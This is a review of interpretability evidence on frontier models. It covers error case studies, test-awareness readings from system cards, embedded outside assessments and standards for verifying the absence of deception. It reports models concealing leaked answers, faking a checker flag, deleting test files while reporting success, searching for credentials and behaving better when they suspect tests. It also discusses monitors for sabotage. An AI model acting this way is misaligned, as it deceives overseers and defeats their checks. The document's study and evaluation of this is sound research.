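The components' contributions to the residual stream along any direction must add up to the total movement in that direction. To find out which attention heads produce the refusal direction in OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson added up the contributions of the heads, the MLPs and the initial embedding, then divided by the actual total. The ratio should have been 1 but was 3.05. The programme's quality check had a minimum of 0.90 but no maximum, so it passed this result.

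The calculation had left out a normalisation step. Llama and Qwen normalise the input to each block, whereas OLMo-3 normalises the output before adding it to the stream. To include this step, Reblitz-Richardson multiplied every contribution to a block's output x by

g = γ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here γ is a set of learned weights, one per dimension, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two heads contribute 4 and 2 before normalisation, and g is 1/3 in the relevant dimension, they add 1.33 and 0.67 to the stream. This correction reduced the ratio from 3.05 to 0.9999. The ratio for Llama, which needs no correction, was 1.0008.

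The new quality check accepts only values between 0.90 and 1.10. Reblitz-Richardson also tested the normalisation formula separately, to one part in a billion, which can catch errors that cancel out and leave the total correct. Because g differs between blocks, the mistake had affected more than the total. Correcting it raised the MLPs' share of the refusal signal from 23% to 38%.

### An outcome already at its ceiling

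GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Reblitz-Richardson could write the beginning of that reasoning for it. An opening that called the request harmful made the model refuse all seven harmless requests. An opening that called the request acceptable did not make it comply with any of seven harmful ones. If R is the size of the effect towards refusal and C the size of the effect towards compliance, the asymmetry is

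A = (R − C) / (R + C) = (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = 1

Reasoning seemed able to push the model towards refusal but never away from it. A confidence interval with a width of zero revealed the error. The interval came from resampling the data, and resampling seven failures always gives seven failures. The rule of three, a common approximation, gives an upper 95% limit of 3/7, or 0.43, for 0 successes out of 7. The exact one-sided limit is 0.35, because 0.65⁷ is about 0.05. The data were therefore compatible with a success rate of one in three.

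The comparison was also unfair because the model already refused the harmful requests firmly, so a moderate push towards compliance might not show in its answers. Researchers can usually avoid this by choosing requests that the model refuses about half the time, but only 5.6% of the harmful requests were in this middle range. Reblitz-Richardson therefore tried openings of increasing strength. The strongest made the model comply with 6 of 10 harmful requests, and with 5 of the same 10 in a repeat, so reasoning can push the model towards compliance as well as refusal.

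The new design also measured movement along the refusal direction to detect shifts too small to change an answer. The activations moved towards compliance, but about one in five random directions showed a change at least as large. Reblitz-Richardson withdrew this measurement as evidence, so the only remaining evidence is the answers to a handful of requests.

### A comparison made after the decision

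The sixth error concerned a difference between Llama and OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between more and less harmful versions of the same request. At layer 16 of Llama, adding harmful content moved the activations 0.142 towards refusal, but removing it moved them only 0.014 away. The asymmetry was (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82, compared with −0.20 in OLMo. The difference of 1.03 had a 95% interval of 0.16 to 1.61, which suggested that refusal in Llama was easier to trigger than to reverse.

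Patching at other layers exposed the problem. Removing harmful content from Llama did reduce refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14, by 0.11 to 0.20. Llama's decision had apparently already formed by layer 16, whereas patching OLMo at that layer still had an effect. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the comparison at layer 12 of both models and found asymmetries of −0.28 and −0.54, so the difference fell to 0.26.

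No interval has been published for this smaller difference. Treating the two models' intervals as independent and roughly symmetrical gives an interval of about −0.1 to 0.6, so there may be no difference. The models still differed in another way at layer 12, where patching only the moral subspace reproduced 85% of the full patch's effect on refusal in Llama but 43% in OLMo.

### A steering result that failed its control

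One result had no successful correction. In an early experiment, Reblitz-Richardson steered models along a harm direction, the difference between their average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Steering reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's, which seemed to show that the direction influences judgement. The experiment did not include random directions of the same length for comparison.

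Reblitz-Richardson later tested 20 random directions on Llama as a control, using 100 items and two steering strengths. The harm direction pushed every item towards "safe" and reversed no judgements at either strength. For the random directions, the 95th percentiles of the share of judgements reversed were 61% and 83% at the two strengths. These directions pushed the model's preferences towards zero, and many of the preferences were already close to zero. Counting reversals therefore cannot show that the harm direction has a special effect. Nobody has repeated the control on Qwen2.5-14B, but the companion paper relies on that model for its claim that the harm direction has a causal effect.

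### Four rules

One of the four rules Reblitz-Richardson draws from these failures is to calibrate each reading against both a null and a positive control at the same position. This programme's calibration still lacks a good non-moral control. The direction that separates the assistant's voice from neutral text had a projection of 0.51 onto OLMo's moral subspace, almost the same as the lowest projection among the moral directions, 0.52. A high projection would therefore not show that a direction represents morality.

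Another rule is to check an erratic result against a second outcome that the same intervention should change. When Reblitz-Richardson patched the content of requests in Llama, the effect on refusal varied widely in size and sign. The same patches changed moral judgements consistently, so the patching itself worked. Llama already refused 83–100% of the harmful requests, which left little room for refusal to rise.

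The third rule is to calculate an experiment's statistical power before running it. For an average over n pairs with standard deviation s, the smallest effect that a standard 5% test will detect 80% of the time is roughly

2.8 × s / √n

In the erratic Llama experiment, s was 0.31 and the median effect was 0.029. Detecting a true average of that size would take about 900 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson needed to divide by this effect, and the interval for the resulting ratio ran from −2.3 to 4.9. A calculation with saved data showed that a larger run of the same design would be futile, so the programme did not do one.

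Power also affects comparisons between effects. With a detection limit of 0.024, an experiment would detect an effect of 0.025 and miss one of 0.023, even though the two are almost equal. An early headline result from 11 pairs of requests relied on this kind of comparison, and a rerun with 23 pairs overturned it. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a confidence interval for the difference between two effects.

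The companion paper does not fully meet this standard. Its main claim is that OLMo's refusals depend on less of the moral subspace than its moral judgements do. Patching up to 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. The paper gives no interval for that gap. A related comparison on 42 pairs found a difference of 0.21, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

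The last rule is to report each intervention's layer relative to the point where the model's decision forms, and to compare models before that point. According to the companion paper, several layers met this condition, and the choice of layer 12 was partly discretionary.

### The limits of one programme's evidence

The rules did not catch the programme's most prominent error. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), an earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson, measured how much random noise a probe can tolerate before its accuracy collapses. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7–15 times as much noise as early ones. But activations grew about eightfold with depth, so the same noise was much smaller relative to the activations in late layers. Adjusting for activation size reduced the ratio to about 2. Reblitz-Richardson found the mistake by rereading the paper from scratch after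 publication, and corrected it in a second version.

In recounting this episode, the case report says that the original paper found late layers more fragile, but that paper found them more robust. The companion paper also still calls three rough checks on OLMo's dimensionality "independent" estimates, although the case report withdraws that description.

All the evidence comes from one author and four models, and each error appeared in only one or two of the models. For example, only OLMo produced the inflated sum, and only GPT-OSS produced the asymmetry of 1. The report includes only errors that someone noticed, so it cannot show how many the programme missed. Its preregistered plans and public data make it easier to check, but no other group has yet tested the rules.

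Some of the six errors are likely to generalise further than others. The inflated sum and the saturated null follow from arithmetic, so one example shows the risk for any model with the same normalisation or an equally dominant dimension. The ceiling and layer effects depend on the requests and on where each model's decision forms, so other researchers would have to check for them case by case. The report does not estimate how many published results contain any of these errors.

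## Readings taken on frontier models before release

Developers usually release a large language model with a system card, a long document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's cards include readings of activations, and several of these readings concern test awareness. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

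Researchers can read a model's output to count how often it says it suspects a test, but they need instruments that measure its internals to detect suspicion it doesn't express. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: steering against test awareness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared average feature strengths in an early version and the finished model, using several sets of scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that strengthened most. In one set, of 100 "honeypot" prompts, the researchers measured features only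 on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested cannot explain the increase.

The labels are less certain. People, not the automated pipeline, wrote the labels for all four features that Anthropic singled out. The same top-ten lists also include features for word fragments and colons in data files, and the feature that grew most on a test about financial crime is labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". Someone reading the full lists without a hypothesis might not have thought of test awareness.

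The researchers got stronger evidence by steering the model, at every token, against each of 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four were differences between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". As a control, they steered against ten random features at the same strength.

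On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and some directions also produced misconduct:

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The random features reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen directions did and produced no misconduct on the honeypots. This is evidence against the idea that any push of that size makes the model misbehave. But the random features matched the length of only the ten feature directions, not the four prompt directions. With ten random directions, the p-value for any single direction also cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 attempts, and the researchers tuned the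 steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the text. The better evidence is that several of the chosen directions led to misconduct and none of the random ones did.

Anthropic discusses two other explanations. A direction might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, so that steering against it weakens both. The company considers this unlikely, since the paired prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses what it is doing when it misbehaves.

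The researchers also checked whether the features matter when nobody steers them. They sampled ten answers to each honeypot prompt from an earlier copy of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the four features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly.

Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good conduct is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It adds that this need not involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time on the honeypots.

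### Claude Opus 4.6: better controls and an oracle

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar experiment with a stricter control than random directions. The control directions came from paired sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The researchers scaled all directions in the same way and steered at a tenth of the typical activation length, which was about the strongest steering possible before the model's output became garbled.

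Only one of four directions for test awareness clearly increased misconduct in automated audits. It contrasted an assistant "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one "having a conversation with a user". The other three also contrasted tests or fiction with real use, but their effects were much smaller. This fits Noël's finding that a direction for test awareness depends heavily on the wording of its prompts. A researcher who had tried only one of the three weaker directions might have concluded that test awareness hardly affects this model.

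Most of the additional misconduct was helping users with misuse or obeying harmful standing instructions. Rates of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes stayed near zero under every direction. Scores on two sets of biology questions did not change, so Anthropic found no evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming on them.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the result. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also arise in real conversations and protect people there. Steering removes the suspicion in both cases, so the result fits both explanations.

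The researchers then used an activation oracle to check whether steering had also removed unspoken suspicion. They sampled 50 tokens from each answer in the blackmail test and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any token mentioned an evaluation. The rate of awareness was very high without steering. Steering lowered it substantially but left it fairly high, while spoken suspicion nearly disappeared.

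False alarms accumulate when one mention among 50 tokens is enough to flag an answer. If an oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of answers from a model with no test awareness. The experiment included no ordinary conversations as a control, so the absolute rates are hard to interpret. The drop under steering is more informative, but steering pushed the same activations the oracle read away from test awareness, so some drop was likely in any case.

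### Claude Mythos Preview: a comparison with ordinary use

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes the missing comparison. The researchers used an activation verbaliser that the company had trained from an earlier version of the same model, without known correct descriptions. They removed audit scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied the verbaliser to the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each of the model's turns. Another model graded the descriptions.

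Of the remaining audit turns, 83.0% showed no test awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness in some form. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the card, gives the breakdown of the last group:

| Evidence of test awareness | Share of audit turns |
|---|---|
| Verbaliser only | 6.5% |
| Model's text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

For comparison, the researchers read 465 transcripts of the company's own coding work with the model. The verbaliser indicated test awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, and the model never mentioned a test.

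The verbaliser therefore reported suspicion roughly 25 times as often in audits as in ordinary use. But the audits involve shutdown threats, dangerous requests and evidence of crimes, while the comparison set consists of coding sessions. A verbaliser that tends to describe any moral dilemma as a safety test would produce the same gap. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings may be more common in high-stakes real conversations. Real conversations about equally serious subjects would be a closer comparison.

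The model itself mentioned a test in 1.1% of all turns, and these turns offer a rough check for misses. The verbaliser clearly indicated awareness in only about a quarter of them, or 0.3% of all turns. In some of the others, the suspicion may have arisen after the colon, while the model was writing. In others, the verbaliser may have given an ambiguous description or missed a suspicion that was already there. The 6.5% figure could therefore be too low as well as too high.

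The reported rate also depends on whether turns or conversations are counted. Unspoken awareness was flagged in 6.5% of turns and at least once in 28.7% of conversations. If flags were independent across turns, a five-turn conversation would have a 29% chance of containing at least one, so the two percentages may describe much the same rate of readings. Neither percentage is the share of conversations that the model "knew" were tests.

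The researchers built a second instrument, a probe, from prompts that announce a test and matching prompts that do not, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser. They had more confidence in cases that both instruments flagged, and they describe four. In one, a credit union customer adds a beneficiary to an account and hints at suicide. The model offers crisis line details and its written reasoning treats the customer as a person in distress, but the verbaliser's output describes an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

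Selected examples like these are weak evidence that the instruments agree. Suppose the verbaliser flags 6.8% of turns and the probe flags its top 5%. Even if the two were unrelated, both would flag 0.34% of turns by chance, or 34 in every 10,000, which is enough to choose four examples from. It remains unknown whether the model suspected a test in the credit union case. The scenarios with the most unspoken awareness showed no obvious difference in alignment scores.

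The researchers repeated the steering experiment on an early version of the model, using three directions for awareness of tests, monitoring and observation. Misconduct increased moderately but remained less frequent than in unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation with misuse again changed the most. Anthropic describes the effects inconsistently, first attributing moderate increases to all three directions and later calling the effects of "the other" directions smaller or not significant.

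### Leads that other evidence can confirm

Readings are easier to judge when researchers have a second source, such as the training record or the model's own text. The clearest example is a geometry problem on which Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but wrote 48. The training data listed 48 as the correct answer, so the model had been rewarded for giving it. An attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output, led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the question. An activation oracle, applied to a token in the question, returned "the standard answer is 48". Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The error in the training data is good independent support for this conclusion because it can be checked without interpreting activations.

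Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's training transcripts using autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The researchers flagged any transcript where a feature's peak strength was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting groups, such as those where Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People then read the most worrying transcripts.

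One transcript was selected for review because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for, and found, files about how its task would be scored. The search is visible in the transcript, so the feature was useful here even if its label is wrong. But this method cannot give a miss rate, because people read only the transcripts it selected.

In another episode, a model had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a query that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number with a deliberately widened margin of error, reasoning in writing that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". That written reasoning is strong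 evidence of concealment by itself. The absence of worrying features during the query gives some support, which the text does not, to the view that the query was an honest mistake.

The evidence is weaker when the model writes nothing about its reasons. When a user told Mythos Preview not to use macros in a task, it used them anyway and set an unused variable called No_macro_used to True at the top of the script. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a trick to mislead a checker. But any reader could infer this from the variable's name, and the verbaliser's descriptions might have come from the name too.

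In a similar case, the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser because these descriptions were persistent, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is possible, but the disagreement could also be evidence against the verbaliser. The model's instructions stated that most of its reward came from passing tests, so grading was already part of the context, and the verbaliser may have made the same error repeatedly. The researchers did not test whether the supposed awareness affected the model's behaviour.

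When researchers steered a model using a labelled feature, the effect was sometimes not what the label suggested. In one session the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering against the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Steering towards it also reduced the search, because the model recognised the risk and refused. In other settings, moderate steering increased misconduct and stronger steering reduced it. The awareness experiments on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview used a single steering strength, so a direction that had no effect at that strength might have one at another.

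Emotion vectors also produced a surprising result. The researchers derive these directions from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. They cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and let it continue while steering it with one of the vectors. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were likewise stronger before destructive actions than before harmless pauses in similar sessions. These results do not show that the model feels calm. The researchers had also picked the vectors from a large panel of candidates.

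All of these analyses used early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic warns that the final model may behave differently.

### Later Claude models

By June 2026, internal readings had become a regular part of Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicate that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. It also reports significant rates of test awareness, not all of which the model puts into words. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This ability is weak evidence that the model suspects it is being tested, because tests and real conversations also differ in wording, length and subject.

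Anthropic has since raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk because of its models' behaviour rather than any reading of their activations. In September 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it changed the estimate from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. It lists interpretability research as one source of evidence, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

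### What outsiders can measure at OpenAI

In all of these cases the company that built the model also built the instruments, chose the examples and wrote the report. Outside evaluators have usually had much less access. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model through an API and could see its raw written reasoning. That is enough to study what a model writes, but not to use a probe or an autoencoder, which need activations. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication.

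OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task: saved copies of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and discussions with staff. With a saved copy and the code to run it, an assessor could in principle apply any instrument in this field.

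Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the task closest to that. According to ITPro, it will analyse models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four. Goodfire promises "deep access" to internal models and systems, and plans to use its platform to monitor training, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment.

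Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, and whether their reasoning about doing so would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

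Critics object mainly to the limits on access. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work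 publicly, so readers will be able to learn some of what it could not examine.

For measurements of internals, Goodfire's two roles matter as much as its access. If developers use an instrument to correct a model during training, its readings become weaker evidence about the corrected model, because training may have removed the signal and left the behaviour. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, although it sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed. If Goodfire's readings guide OpenAI's training in the same way, an independent check of the finished model would need instruments that were not used in that training.

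## Standards a verification claim would have to meet

An outside assessor with a copy of a model's weights could apply any of the instruments in this field, but would still need to know which readings justify reporting that the model has, or lacks, a property such as a hidden tendency to deceive. Researchers proposed several standards in 2025 and 2026, but none covers everything such a report would need, partly because "verified" can refer to claims of very different strength.

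### Four claims of rising strength

If a probe separates a model's lies from its honest answers, someone might go on to make any of these claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Activations differ between lies and honest answers | Accuracy on new examples, compared with null models and control tasks |
| The model uses it | Changing this direction changes how often the model lies | Interventions, compared with random changes of the same size |
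| It is the named property | The direction represents lying and not disobedience or topic | An exact definition, and examples in which lying and its usual companions occur separately |
| The property is absent | The model has no hidden tendency to lie | A miss rate and a detection limit, measured on models that have the property and resemble this one |

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework, sorts claims about circuits into five tiers. In its *Verdicts*, a probing result without an intervention stays in the lowest tier, "Proposed", however accurate the probe is. To reach the next tier, a researcher must show that disrupting the component harms the behaviour more than disrupting random components of the same size. The weakest type of evidence determines the tier, so an unreliable measurement keeps a claim at the bottom even if the other evidence is good.

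How a researcher removes components can change the conclusion. GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John seems sufficient when average activations replace everything outside it, but its score falls below 0.50 when activations from other inputs are used instead.

Evidence of use also matters for calling a state a "belief". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees. A report that a model "believes" something may therefore need to include how fully the state meets those criteria.

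An intervention that changes lying may change many other things too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, measure this with

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects on all tested behaviours|

If disrupting a component changes refusal by 0.6 and three other behaviours by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its specificity, the share of the total change that falls on refusal, is 0.6. A component that affected all four equally would score 0.25. The score depends on which other behaviours the researcher tests, and even a high score does not identify what the component represents.

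*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes different rules for positive and negative results. A positive result counts only if it passes a specificity control, the tested direction and its control change the activations by comparable amounts, and the examples isolate the variable that the claim names. A negative result supports only the conclusion "not established", because the model may use an untested pathway.

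### The proposed standards compared

Mechanistic Validity has five parts, one of which concerns the instruments themselves. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* gives that part six criteria:

| Criterion | What the researcher must show |
|---|---|
| Reliability | A reliability of at least 0.7 across two samples of prompts, or a 95% interval no wider than 0.10 |
| Invariance | Scores on matched circuits vary no more between model sizes than between random seeds |
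| Baseline separation | A score more than 0.10 above that for random vectors, and a comparison with an untrained network |
| Sensitivity | An AUC of at least 0.80 on known circuits and non-circuits, and an area under the precision-recall curve of at least 0.50 |
| Calibration | A comparison with at least one published value for a similar task |
| Construct coverage | Different scores for things that theory distinguishes, and separate prompts for finding and testing a circuit |

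Explicit pass marks are useful because they make it possible to fail, but these are conventions. The framework's justification for the 0.7 threshold is that a less reliable instrument contributes more noise than signal. But it defines reliability as the true scores' share of the total variance, so noise exceeds signal only when reliability is below 0.5.

An instrument can also pass the reliability test and still give misleading results. Noël's directions for test awareness would have scored very well when the task texts were resampled, even though they depended heavily on how the framing was worded.

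The calibration criterion is weaker than calibration in metrology, which requires known values of the target property. In the framework's example, an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48 is publishable because earlier results range from 0.40 to 0.60. Agreement with those results would not reveal an error that they all share. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement-Theoretic Evidence* describes calibration as a match between an instrument's confidence and its accuracy, which is closer to the usual meaning.

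*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reporting procedure but sets no thresholds for passing. Researchers state the behaviour they want to explain, the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations they will consider and how they will score errors. They then report the best explanation's remaining error and uncertainty, how it compares with null models and how far the claim extends. If several explanations fit equally well, they report all of them. Much of this takes little compute, since shuffling labels or rotating activations needs at most one extra pass through the network. The procedure exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses.

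The protocol from Barez and colleagues scores a method on five dimensions: whether its importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it explains, how stable it is, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether the explanation helps people. The last score is how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. Researchers must report results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable results. Barez and colleagues accept that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that a full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies.

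| Standard | Requires | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity, measurement criteria | Stability, baselines, known positive and negative cases | How common the property is in use, and whether known cases resemble the unknown one |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Stated assumptions, uncertainty, null models, all explanations that fit | Pass marks, and tests on models known to have the property |
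| Barez and colleagues | Five dimensions, baselines, failures | Hit and false-alarm rates on known cases |
| Joshi and colleagues | A statement of the assumptions behind each causal claim | Claims that avoid causal words |

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the last gap, which exists because a paper can avoid their requirement by describing its results in non-causal terms. None of the four standards requires a detection limit. Wilam's nine checks and Reblitz-Richardson's four rules overlap with these standards, but each set came from a single research programme.

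In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud adds a demanding test. A researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before anyone generates the test data, and checks it on models that were not used to develop the explanation. Registering the prediction first makes it much harder to adjust the explanation to fit the data.

Current methods do poorly against even short lists of standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three criteria. Probing clearly meets only the reproducibility criterion, which sparse autoencoders fail.

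*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether a circuit claim is stable enough to submit as evidence to an overseer. Different defensible analyses of one model on one task led to nine different claims about which layers the circuit occupied and how many components it had. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73% of the time, but the limit set in advance was 20%. The most common claim came from 41% of analyses, but even the loosest requirement was 80%. Some of the differences are mild, such as a "sparse" or a "moderate" circuit in the same late layers. Counting only disagreements about early, middle or late layers lowers the disagreement rate to 57%, which is still well above the limit.

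### How often an alarm is right

The chance that a detector's alarm is correct depends on the detector's error rates and on how common the thing it detects is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies, raises a false alarm on 1% of honest answers, and is used where one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers there are 100 lies, of which it catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. So 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

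The general formula, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to the screening of people, is

share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

Here π is the base rate, the share of cases that are real, s is the hit rate and q is the false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 90%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
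| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 8% |

The AUC is the same in every row of a column because it does not depend on the base rate. If the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a 90% hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate implies an AUC of about 0.995. The detector would easily pass the framework's AUC requirement, even though 11 out of 12 of its alarms would be false.

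*Telling FIBS* compared ways of catching AI agents that sabotage their work, at a realistic setting of one false alarm in 100. Of the steps the largest Qwen agent took after it began its sabotage, the best kind of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than a separate language model acting as monitor did. That is a real advantage, but it does not remove the base-rate problem.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns fraud, recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are right, over a plausible range of base rates, because the exact rate is unknown. It also suggests checking only high-stakes decisions, where deception is likely to be more common. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a second alarm on the same answer raises the chance of a lie from 8% to 89%. If both detectors respond to the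 same confound, the second alarm may add almost nothing.

### What 60 successes can show

If an instrument finds the property in all 60 reference models known to have it, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate at about 3/60, or 5%. An instrument that missed 5% of such models would still have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding the property in all 60. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 models without a miss, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

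This calculation treats the models as independent. AuditBench's 56 models cover only 14 behaviours, each implanted in four ways. If 60 models covered 15 behaviours in the same way, and the instrument always succeeded or failed on all four versions together, there would be only 15 independent tests, and the upper limit would be about 18%.

The limit also applies only to models like the 60. The detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested was close to chance on spontaneous lies, yet more successes on instructed lies would still have lowered its calculated limit. Some changes to a model are harmless. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results hardly changed when they refitted the probe to the activations of the further-trained models. An evaluator has to check this for each kind of change.

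### Why absence needs a detection limit

A claim that a model lacks a property needs to state how much of that property could be present without the test detecting it. Similarly, a chemist who finds no lead in a water sample reports that the level is below some amount, such as one microgram per litre, because a smaller amount could have gone undetected.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a probe gives different readings in two situations, the activations must differ. Matching readings don't show that the activations are the same, unless the probe preserves everything in them. For example, the probe from the beginning of this reference, with weights (0.8, 0.1, −0.4) and a bias of −0.6, gives a score of 0.7 for both the activation (2, −1, 0.5) and the activation (1.5, 3, 0.5). In a model with 8,192 numbers per token, a linear probe's score stays the same under any change at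 right angles to its one direction.

A detector's hit rate also depends on how much lying raises the score. Suppose honest answers have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and lies have the same spread around a higher average. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest answers. The detector then catches 90% of lies if lying raises the average score by 3.61, but only 37% if it raises it by 2, and 9% if it raises it by 1. The detection limit for a 90% hit rate is therefore 3.61, and finding nothing is weak evidence against lies that raise the score by less. This limit is in units of the probe's score, and nobody has a theory for converting it into an amount of dishonesty.

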